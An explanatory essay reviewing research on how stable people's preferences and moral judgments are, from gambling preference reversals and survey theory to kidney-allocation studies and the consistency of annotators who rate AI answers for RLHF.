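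Some annotation tasks ask annotators to choose between two answers, and others ask them to score each answer separately. An annotator might choose the more accurate of two answers but give the friendlier one a higher score, because accuracy is easy to compare but hard to score on its own. If so, a reward model trained on the choices would learn to favour accuracy, and one trained on the scores would learn to favour friendliness, even though the same person provided both.

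### Could people simply be unsure?

Some economists think reversals show that preferences are imprecise. A person who isn't sure what a bet is worth has a range of prices that all seem reasonable. The range is narrow for the safe bet, since nobody would ask more than $4 for a bet that pays at most $4. It is wider for the long shot, where any price up to $16 is not obviously wrong. People who pick a price from each range will therefore often price the long shot higher, even if they slightly prefer the safe bet.

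If this idea is right, the safe bet should have the wider range, and the reversals should go the other way, when people express a bet's worth as a chance of winning instead of a sum of money. Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, found reversals in both directions and could account for both with a model of imprecise preferences.

But imprecision doesn't explain everything. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, had 184 people consider an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50. They measured what each bet was worth to each person in two ways. They asked for a value directly, four times for each bet, and they offered repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money to estimate the sum at which the person would take the bet half the time. Participants also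 chose between the two bets eight times.

| How the value of each bet was found | Chose the safe bet, valued the long shot more | Chose the long shot, valued the safe bet more |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from repeated choices | 12 people | 1 person |
| Stated directly | 117 people | 1 person |

So people's choices are mostly consistent with each other, allowing for some randomness, but they conflict with the values people state. On average, people said the long shot was worth £18.32, but their choices implied £6.55. Eighty-five people valued it at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, and still chose the safe bet all eight times. Someone who was merely unsure would have chosen the long shot at least occasionally.

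The stated values were also consistent with one another. People who put a high value on one long shot tended to put a high value on another (a rank correlation of 0.92). But the value a person stated for a long shot had almost no relation to the value implied by their choices about the same bet (0.17). A researcher who used only one of these methods would have found consistent answers and had no reason to suspect that the other method gives a different ranking. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which method reveals what people truly prefer.

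### Answering from whatever comes to mind

People answering a political question have to combine several concerns into one answer, and they may not think of the same concerns each time. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) call any reason for favouring one side of an issue a *consideration*. They argue that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues and answer by averaging the ones that happen to come to mind. Considerations that people have thought about recently come to mind more easily.

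Suppose Ines has seven reasons to favour the cycle lane and three to oppose it. If a single reason comes to mind, and each is equally likely, she will answer "for" 70% of the time and, like the supporter of public spending with the same odds, give the same answer twice only 58% of the time. If more reasons come to mind and she goes with the majority, her answers become more stable:

| Reasons that come to mind | Answers "for" | Gives the same answer twice |
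|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 70% |
| 5 | 92% | 85% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

The only thing about Ines that changes between the rows is how many of her own reasons she thinks of. When she thinks of seven, she always answers "for", because at most three of them can be against.

The same arithmetic shows how wording can change people's answers without telling them anything new. Suppose three of her reasons come to mind, one because the council's letter mentions it and the other two by chance. If the letter mentions a reason against, such as the shopkeepers' takings, she answers "for" 58% of the time. If it mentions a reason for, such as the injured child, she answers "for" 92% of the time.

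In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among people who had first answered whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

Zaller and Feldman tested the theory in a 1987 survey that recorded people's thoughts as well as their answers in two interviews a month apart. In May, one teacher firmly supported more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention the schools. The teacher had two strong opinions, and thought of one in May and the other in June. This doesn't fit the explanation Converse would have suspected, that the teacher had no opinion, or the one Achen would have, that the question was vague.

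Half of the respondents explained their answers right after giving them. Among people whose remarks in both interviews all favored one side, 87% to 96% took the same side both times, depending on the question. Among those whose remarks were evenly balanced, 50% to 59% did, though this group had only 7 to 11 people per question.

However, what people said in a single interview hardly predicted whether their answers would change. They were often unaware of the conflict while answering, as the teacher seems to have been. An annotator who gives a confident verdict and a good reason could therefore be as likely to change that verdict as one who hesitates.

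One of the theory's predictions failed. If more considerations make answers more stable, people who think before answering should be more consistent. But the half of the respondents who talked through the issue first were no more consistent than those who answered straight away, and among people who knew little about politics, they were less consistent. On a question about guaranteed jobs, the correlation between less-informed people's answers in the two interviews was 0.45 for those who talked first and 0.68 for those who answered first. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the people who answered first could say that they had no interest in the issue, and many of the less-informed ones did. But Zaller and Feldman also mention experiments by Timothy Wilson in which giving reasons made attitudes less reliable. People looking for reasons may find the ones that are easy to put into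 words and overlook how they feel.

Zaller later changed his mind about how much of public opinion his theory covers. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), he stands by the core idea of his 1992 book, that people answer from a sample of considerations. But he thinks the book neglected opinions that politicians can't easily shape and surveys don't capture well, such as hatred of taxes. He gives the example of President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would throw him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism, although polls showed no such depth of feeling. Many people also repeat their party's position in surveys but give it little weight when they vote. So people can construct answers to a pollster's questions and still have firm views that the questions don't cover.

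### When the order of questions matters for good reasons

A person's answer can change even when her preference hasn't. Sometimes what a person wants on one issue depends on the outcome of another. Political scientists call such preferences *nonseparable*. For example, a resident might want the cycle lane only if the council also builds a car park behind the high street. If a survey asks about the lane first, she has to guess whether the car park will be built. If it asks about the car park first, she may assume it will be built when she answers the question about the lane. Her answers depend on the order of the questions even though she knows exactly what she wants.

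Dean Lacy tested this in two survey experiments, reported in *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001). Nonseparable preferences explained the effects of question order, but political knowledge, party and ideology did not. If order effects came mainly from people without opinions, one would expect the least informed people to show them most.

The experiment with the communist reporters may be a case of this. Someone who believes in treating both countries alike would let Russian reporters in if Russia lets American ones in. The earlier question reminds them of that condition. It is hard to tell from the percentages alone whether people were applying a principle they already held or responding to a consideration they would otherwise have ignored.

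Annotators often have to guess details that the prompt leaves out, too. An annotator might want a chatbot to include a safety warning for a teenager but not for a nurse. If the prompt doesn't identify the user, her choice depends on whom she imagines. She may look inconsistent, but she would be consistent if the prompt included the user's age and job.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

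Answers can vary even when the preference behind them is stable. People can also answer consistently without having a stable preference. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. The sales were real, although each student could buy at most one product.

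The digits were irrelevant to the keyboard's worth, but the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 for it on average, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. An irrelevant number that pulls people's estimates towards it is called an *anchor*. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine more than a lower-rated one.

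Students might not know what keyboards cost, so the researchers also had 132 people listen to an unpleasant high-pitched sound for 30 seconds. They asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would need to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Although they had all just heard the sound and knew how annoying it was, those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40.

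Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices and that their first decision determines where in that range they end up. Someone who would pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine, and from $10 to $50 for a rare one, might agree to buy the ordinary wine for $25 because that was the number in front of her. To be consistent, she must then value the rare wine at more than $25. Each later answer fits the ones before, so her choices seem to come from settled values, but a different first number would have led to equally consistent answers at different prices.

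Consistent answers are poor evidence that someone held a value before being asked. A person who remembers her earlier answers and dislikes contradicting herself will be consistent either way. An annotator might decide early in a session that longer answers are more helpful, perhaps because the first long answer happened to be good, and apply this rule to the next two hundred comparisons. She would agree with herself almost perfectly. Her explanations wouldn't show whether she already held this view, because people sometimes defend choices they never made, which psychologists call choice blindness.

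The size of the anchoring effect is in doubt. Bergman and colleagues (2010) found it again when they repeated the experiment with products. But Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. When Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment with the unpleasant sound, the effect was smaller and they couldn't rule out chance. These results don't justify concluding that any arbitrary number can triple what people will pay. But the argument about consistency holds even with a smaller effect, as long as people take their earlier answers as a guide to later ones.

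In the product experiment, the prices students gave were partly arbitrary, but nearly all the students ranked the keyboard above the trackball, whatever their social security number. If annotators behave similarly, their choice between two answers may be more reliable than their rating of how much better the chosen one is. That would be a reason to reduce the grades to a simple choice, although the gambling experiments show that choices also depend on the format.

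### Do people discover their preferences with practice?

In 1996 Plott, who had failed to get rid of preference reversals in 1979, proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which holds that people have underlying preferences but need practice to find out what they are. According to Plott, people who face an unfamiliar task act impulsively and make mistakes. With repetition, incentives and feedback, they come to choose what they really want. On this view, most of the experiments tested people before they had had enough practice.

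There is some evidence for this. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money for being inconsistent. But people who lose money whenever they contradict themselves will learn to be consistent, and they can do this without discovering anything about what they want. They could adjust either their prices or their choices to make the two match.

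A better test is whether people given different arbitrary starting points reach the same answer as they gain experience. The starting point's influence should fade if they are discovering a preference they already had, and last if they are building on their first answer. Ariely and colleagues found that experience did not reduce this influence, which counts against Plott's view, but the doubts about the size of their effects apply here too.

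Even if Plott is right, annotators may not get the kind of practice he has in mind. They make plenty of judgments but rarely experience the results. If their feedback is about whether they followed the guidelines or agreed with their colleagues, they will get better at those things, which isn't the same as learning what they prefer.

The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson made a different objection in 2008, arguing that people have *inherent preferences*, which are lasting dispositions to like or dislike things, including things they haven't come across yet. A shopper who has never thought about pillows may choose the "medium" one because it is in the middle, and that choice is constructed. But whether she sleeps well on it depends on her neck and her habits, not on how the shop arranged the shelf. Experiments in which people never use what they choose will tend to reveal constructed preferences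 and miss inherent ones.

This seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Slovic describes. An annotator could pick the more flattering of two answers because it reads well, yet still be disposed to find a flattering assistant annoying after a week. The label would record her choice, but somebody would learn of her disposition only by asking her after that week.

### From fully formed values to almost none

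All this suggests that people have ready-made preferences about some things and not about others. In the 1991 paper "Value elicitation: is there anything in there?", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff laid out the possibilities as a range. At one end is the view that people have *articulated values*, meaning they already have an answer to almost any question about what they want, and a researcher only has to ask clearly. At the other end is the view that they have only a few *basic values*, such as wanting to be healthy or fair, and have to work out nearly everything else when asked. In between, people have stable views on some matters and from some angles, and have to fill in the rest.

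Fischhoff thought the answer depends on the topic. People are more likely to have articulated values about things that are familiar, that matter to them personally and whose consequences they have experienced. They are also more likely to have them when there are few consequences to weigh and the question comes in a form they are used to. This would explain why an annotator might have a firm opinion about rudeness, which most adults have experienced, but not about political neutrality. The annotator probably has to work out an answer about neutrality from more general values, using any help the instructions and the two texts provide.

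If researchers assume that people have articulated values when they don't, the way they ask will supply part of the answer, and they will then report that answer as what people want. If they instead assume that people have only basic values, they may offer new perspectives to someone like Ruth, who had already thought the matter through, and unsettle a view she had good reasons to keep.

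## How often do people change their answer to the same moral question?

People expect moral judgments to be steadier than tastes. A friend can order pasta one day and pizza the next without explaining herself, but if she calls capital punishment immoral on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday, people will expect a reason. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) draw this contrast in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* and knew of only one earlier study that had directly tested this expectation.

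We can't use Fischhoff's range from articulated to basic values to predict whether people have ready-made values about questions of life and death. Such values are more likely because these questions are important to people, but less likely because few people have ever had to decide one.

### Who should get the kidney?

In the studies that most resemble annotation, a group of researchers based mainly at Duke University paid people to choose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney.

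Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave participants 60 such pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the sides and the order of the facts shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, but many dropped out, and the results come from the 19 and 52 who gave at least half of the answers.

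On the pairs designed to be easy, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. Four other pairs really divided the participants, and on those, people departed from their usual answer between 10% and 14% of the time. (The paper's abstract puts instability on controversial pairs at 10–18%.)

In one of the four cases, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependent and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three. Patient A received 53% of the choices, but the average participant chose the same patient 86% of the time. So the nearly even split came more from people disagreeing with one another than from individuals changing their answers.

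Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why participants sometimes answered the same question differently. In the second study, they saw a confirmation window after each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change their choice less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On the pair just described, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others.

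Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with far more people. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart. Each session again had 60 comparisons, now with eight facts about each patient, including past violent crimes and number of dependent children. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session.

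Both teams measured *response stability* for each person and each repeated comparison:

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the person gave their more frequent answer}}{\text{times the person saw the comparison}}$$

Someone who chooses Patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 80% and an instability of 20%. Keswani and colleagues found average instabilities of 6% to 20%, and instability was higher for comparisons that involved more trade-offs.

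An instability of 20% can mean that people contradict themselves more than one time in five. Someone who has an 80% chance of choosing A each time will give the same answer on two occasions only 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), which is hardly better than Converse's 13 in 20. If the 20% is an average across a group in which 60% of people always give the same answer and 40% choose between the two options at random, two answers will match 80% of the time. The true figure should lie between these.

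The measure also makes random answers look more stable than they are. Someone who came to three sessions saw each repeated comparison six times. If they had tossed a coin every time, they would usually still have chosen one patient more often than the other, and their instability would have averaged about 34%, not 50%. So an instability of 20% is more than half of what coin-tossing would produce, while 6% is much less than half.

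### Do people also change how they decide?

The researchers wanted to know whether people were applying the same rule each time. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each participant's 60 answers from one session, did the same for the next session, and had both models predict the person's choices in 10,000 random comparisons. *Model stability* is the agreement between the two sets of predictions, corrected for chance:

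$$\text{model stability} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Model stability is 0.70 if the two models agree on 85% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance. It fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

They then divided the participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups:

| | Stable model | Unstable model |
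|---|---|---|
| **Stable responses** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Unstable responses** | 55 people | 153 people |

The table shows that the two kinds of instability usually go together. It doesn't show that half of all people have unstable morals, because dividing people at the median puts about half of them in the unstable category no matter how consistent everyone is.

People with stable responses came to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues point out that these explanations call for opposite treatment of the later answers, and that choices alone can't show which is right. (Which of two conflicting answers should count is a separate question.)

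People with unstable responses kept weighing many features. In the group of 153, the weights also shifted a good deal between sessions. This shift may only reflect the unstable responses, because a model fitted to 60 erratic answers will produce different weights each time even if the person's values haven't changed.

Boerstler and colleagues had made a similar comparison. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, and models of different people agreed on about 73%. The gap is not a fair measure of how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the two sets of models were fitted to different amounts of data. The researchers fitted each same-person model to a single session, but fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions. The same-person models therefore had much less data and must have been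 noisier. Even for simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, agreement reached only 89%.

Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on some of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. When they trained GPT-2, an old language model, on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points, but GPT-2 did worse than the individual networks in all four groups. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict a choice that the person makes differently on different days.

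### Are the unstable answers just close calls?

Both teams found that people change their answers most often on comparisons that are difficult for them. The teams used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gives each feature, then used those weights to compute a priority score for each patient. The closer the two patients' scores, the more difficult the comparison is for that person.

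The method Keswani and colleagues used partly builds in the link between difficulty and instability. Someone who answers erratically will appear to give little weight to anything, so their scores will be close together on every comparison and they will seem to find everything difficult. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. On the controversial pairs, they still found a correlation of 0.43 between the gap in scores and response stability. But they estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs, so wavering on a pair could itself bring its two scores closer together. Keswani and colleagues avoided this second problem by using only the answers to the other comparisons. Since neither study has the other's weakness, the link is probably real.

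Answers are least stable when the choice is close, which makes the instability less alarming. Someone who sees little difference between two patients isn't abandoning a principle by choosing the other one later. However, Boerstler and colleagues note that the difficult comparisons are also the most informative. Anyone can guess that people would rather save the patient who gains more on every count, but to learn how someone trades years of life against time on the waiting list, researchers need answers to the close calls.

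The participants in these studies were members of the public with no stake in the outcome, and doctors or kidney patients might be more or less consistent. The patients in the questions were fictional. The sessions covered days or weeks, so the results don't show whether people's views change over years. Fewer than a third of those who started the larger study completed three valid sessions, and the researchers discarded sessions in which someone failed an attention check. The people who remained were probably more conscientious than average, which would make the instability figures too low for paid raters in general.

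### Changing one's mind while explaining it

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about how they make kidney allocation decisions. They used two of the pairs on which many of Boerstler's participants had changed their answers, and asked the interviewees to explain their choices.

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature should count at all. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but while comparing two patients, began to treat those hours as a sign of the patient's future quality of life and gave them weight. Two others revised their view of dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

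Some participants said they needed more information about the patients, which might change their decision. If they assume one thing today and another next week, they will choose differently while applying the same values. The same applies to the annotator who has to imagine who is using the chatbot. Another participant chose a patient because ten more years would let a child grow up with a parent, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

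In most of these cases, people seem to have thought of something relevant that they had overlooked, which is a better reason to change an answer than fatigue. But the changes happened in a single conversation in which someone kept asking for reasons. Wilson found that explaining an attitude can make it less reliable, so the interviews may have caused some of the changes. It's unclear whether people also revise their views this way when they click through 60 comparisons alone.

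### The same dilemma a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked directly for reasoned changes in people's answers. They gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which a character could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again about a week later.

The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, mostly by a small amount. On average, 14% of judgments reversed, crossing the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or the other way round. The reversal rate ranged from 8%, for a dilemma about transplanting organs, to 20%. Another 11% of judgments moved onto or off the neutral midpoint, and the remaining three-quarters stayed on the same side.

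The reversals averaged 3.6 points on a scale whose ends are six points apart, so they weren't just small shifts around the middle.

If instability came from a few people who had no views, most participants would never have reversed a judgment and a minority would have done so repeatedly. The actual pattern is close to what one would expect if every judgment by every person had the same 14% chance of reversing:

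| Dilemmas on which a person reversed | Actual share of people | Expected with a 14% chance each time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 40% |
| One | 33% | 40% |
| Two | 16% | 16% |
| Three or more | 5% | 4% |

If instead 28% of people tossed a coin on every dilemma and everyone else had fixed views, answers would also reverse 14% of the time, but about 72% of people would never reverse. So the black-and-white model fails here, at least if it means that the same people lack views on all six dilemmas.

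When 241 of the participants came back for a third round, the odds that they would reverse their judgment on a dilemma were about five times as high if they had already reversed it before. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take this as evidence against reasoned changes of mind, which should last. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma through thinking or discussion, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. The results fit Zaller and Feldman's theory better, because someone whose considerations on one dilemma are evenly balanced could go either way each time while holding a firm view on the other five.

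The evidence so far doesn't suggest that people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas are unusually unstable, even though these dilemmas deliberately set one moral concern against another. On a widely used questionnaire about general moral principles, one team found test-retest correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 and another found 0.46 to 0.75. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared dilemmas with two such questionnaires in one study and found that answers to all three were about equally stable.

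### How much does the wording matter?

Asking people again after a week shows that some judgments change, but not why. Framing experiments test whether the wording of a question affects the answer. In the best-known example, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. When a programme's description said that 200 people would be saved, 72% favoured it over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When the description said that 400 people would die, which is the same outcome, 22% favoured it.

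That is an unusually large effect. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with nearly 50,000 participants. When different people saw each wording, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Small experiments with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, probably because they were never published, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22. On a question that divides people evenly, an effect of 0.50 means that roughly 61% approve under one wording and 39% under the other, while an effect of 0.22 means about 55% and 45%.

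So most judgments stay the same when the wording changes. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, defends moral intuitions on this basis. In one experiment she cites, participants rated how wrong it was for a man selling his car to lie about a defect, both to a stranger and to a friend. Among those who read about the stranger first, 88% thought lying to the friend was worse, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton concludes that the order determined the judgment of 22% of people, and that the other 78% would have judged the same way in either order.

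McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their answer. They are right, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that 34% of people would think lying to the friend worse only if they read about the stranger first, and 12% only if they read about the friend first. The group figures would still be 88% and 66%, but the order would affect 46% of people. The experiment therefore shows only that a majority would keep their judgment, and that majority could be anywhere from a narrow 54% to 78%.

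Researchers can narrow the range by showing both versions to the same people, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recommend in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. Only 19 of the 109 articles that McDonald and colleagues reviewed contributed results from such experiments.

Counting reversals also misses changes in how strongly people hold a judgment. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that these changes matter even if people mostly stay on the same side. They would matter for annotation too, wherever developers use an annotator's grade as well as their choice.

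### Does expertise help?

In two papers published in 2012 and 2015, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether people who think about ethics for a living give steadier answers. They gave professional philosophers and other academics familiar dilemmas in different orders. Some came from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or, in another version, pushes a man into its path. People who have just considered pushing the man tend to be less willing to approve of diverting the trolley.

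The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else. It also influenced which general moral principles they endorsed afterwards. In the second paper, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they had already held a stable opinion on the issue, so an annotator's assurance that she has a settled view may be weak evidence that her answer will stay the same.

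Changes in question order can't explain the reversals that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found, because each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order both times. They may explain some of the instability in the kidney studies, where the order changed with every session.

### When the answer people want isn't on the list

The method of asking can matter even more than the wording. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) found that moral judgments can reverse in the same way as the prices and choices in Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambling experiments. When people judged two actions separately, they thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one person indirectly to save a few, but they judged the indirect killing worse when they compared the two side by side.

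A similar problem arose with the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable accident. Visitors had to pick one of two outcomes in each scenario. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. On average, visitors spared the young over the old and people of high social status over those of low status.

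The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that visitors had no way to say that the car should treat people equally. When they added this option, many people chose it. In their view, the forced choice had largely produced the apparent preference for some kinds of people over others.

Awad and colleagues defended the use of dilemmas in a reply published alongside the critique. A good argument for their position is that a forced choice doesn't have to produce a preference. If visitors had been indifferent to age, they would have spared the young and the old about equally often over millions of scenarios, and the estimated preference would have been close to zero. The estimate wasn't close to zero, so many visitors must have taken age into account.

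Someone can spare the child when she has to choose and still think that car manufacturers should not be allowed to program cars to consider age. If she gives both answers every time she is asked, neither is unstable or mistaken, because they answer different questions. Moral Machine participants answered only the first question.

Participants in the kidney studies also had to choose one of the two patients. A participant who firmly believed that both had an equal claim and that a lottery should decide between them couldn't say so. If she picked one at random each time, her response stability would be among the lowest in the study, even though her view never changed.

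## How consistent are the people who rate AI answers?

The kidney researchers repeated questions on purpose, but people who rate AI answers rarely see the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore searched two public datasets for accidental repeats and near-repeats. They presented the results in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in a revised version of their paper *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*.

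### Four types of answer

They sort annotators' answers into four types, each with its own warning sign and remedy:

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference. The annotator answers because the task demands it | A different answer when asked again | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A different answer when the wording changes | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
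| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, such as confusion about the scale | Illogical scores, such as a high one for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator's own values or tastes, possibly not fully settled | The same answer on different days and in different words | Train on it |

The signs are less reliable than the table suggests. A constructed preference like Ines's can stay the same when the question is repeated, while the teacher with two strong opinions about spending would give inconsistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that one answer can have features of several types and that classifying answers takes judgment.

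They propose four tests. Each compares answers that should agree if the annotator has a preference:

- *Temporal consistency*: the same item at different times.
- *Framing consistency*: the same content in different words.
- *Order consistency*: the same two answers in the opposite order.
- *Cross-item consistency*: different items that bear on the same value.

For the first three tests, an annotator's score is the share of items on which her two answers match. On a 100-point scale, the suggested rule is to count two ratings as a match if they are within about 15 points of each other. None of the tests detects when annotators understand "helpful" differently but each applies their own understanding consistently.

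### PRISM and PluriHarms

The existing data allowed only the first two tests, and neither dataset was built for them.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, and 21 language models. Up to four models answered a participant's opening message. The participant scored each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the interface recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to every later message, and the participant scored both. The two answers usually differed because the models' output is partly random.

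*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people score the same 150 prompts for harm, with no prompt repeated. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a request for help with child trafficking. Annotators saw only the prompts, without any AI answers. To cover the whole range, the researchers had a language model rewrite thousands of prompts in eleven versions each, from harmless to clearly harmful. They took most of the final 150 from the middle of the range, where they expected disagreement.

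### What do the percentages count?

Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave on similar prompts. They measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that related texts get similar numbers. On a scale with a maximum of 1, they required a similarity of at least 0.90 in PRISM and 0.70 in PluriHarms. In PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%). In PluriHarms, which has seven pairs of similar prompts with about 100 people scoring each, the scores differed by that much in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%).

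Embedding similarity is only a rough guide to whether two texts mean the same thing, so these figures are not a reliable measure of how often annotators contradict themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate the similarity of 90 pairs of AI answers. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.42 with people's ratings of how close the meanings were. One pair with an embedding similarity of 0.85 received 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning.

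Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of the seven PluriHarms pairs, one prompt is more harmful than the other. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. They expected people to score the second prompt higher, and people scored it 23 points higher on average. On these four pairs, a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction is a sensible response, and the researchers count it as consistent in the more detailed analysis in their appendix. Going by the percentages given there, about 106 of the 240 gaps are of this kind. If they are no longer counted as inconsistent, the rate falls from 35.7% to about 20%.

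The PRISM figure has a similar problem. In 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the participant had sent the same message both times, but the model's answers were identical in only 65. In the other cases, the participant may have given the two answers different scores just because one was better.

The appendix also reports a much higher figure for PRISM. The median annotator's scores differ by at least 15 points in 56.4% of her similar pairs. This is compatible with the 19.9% because the two figures describe different collections of pairs. The 19.9% comes from 683 pairs, while the appendix applies the same two thresholds to 43,933.

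The size of the larger collection suggests that it consists of pairs of different answers to the same opening message. PRISM participants were supposed to hold six conversations, and four answers to an opening message can be paired in six ways, so each participant would produce up to 36 pairs. The larger collection has about 31 per annotator, roughly as expected, since some models failed to respond in time. If the pairs do come from there, the 56.4% mostly shows that people gave different scores to answers from different models, as Kirk and colleagues had asked them to.

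The share of annotators with at least one gap is even less informative, because it rises with the number of pairs per person. It is 27% in the small PRISM collection and 99% in the large one.

### Forty-four identical answers

The best evidence of inconsistency in PRISM comes from 44 pairs of scores for which the message, answer and model were identical. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One annotator sent "Hello", got "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and gave that reply scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same accurate explanation of whether one can bury a geocache (a container hidden for others to find) 89 and 15.

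Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by type:

| Subject of the message | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Contested values | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Tasks, such as writing a story | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **25 (57%)** | **14 (32%)** | **4 (9%)** | **1 (2%)** |

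In one case the researchers classed as a constructed preference, an annotator asked whether Kanye West is a good role model and gave the model's neutral reply scores of 87 and 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. In a case they classed as an artifact, the model merely repeated the user's message and received scores of 47 and 1. The only case they counted as a genuine preference involved a model that agreed with a user's political statement. It received scores of 63 and 85, which might come from someone who cares about the issue but hasn't made up their mind.

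The 57% covers only the 44 cases in the table, all included because their scores were far apart, so it doesn't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. To estimate how common non-attitudes are, one would also need to know how many identical answers received similar scores, and why. Ghafouri and colleagues say their method can't provide such a rate.

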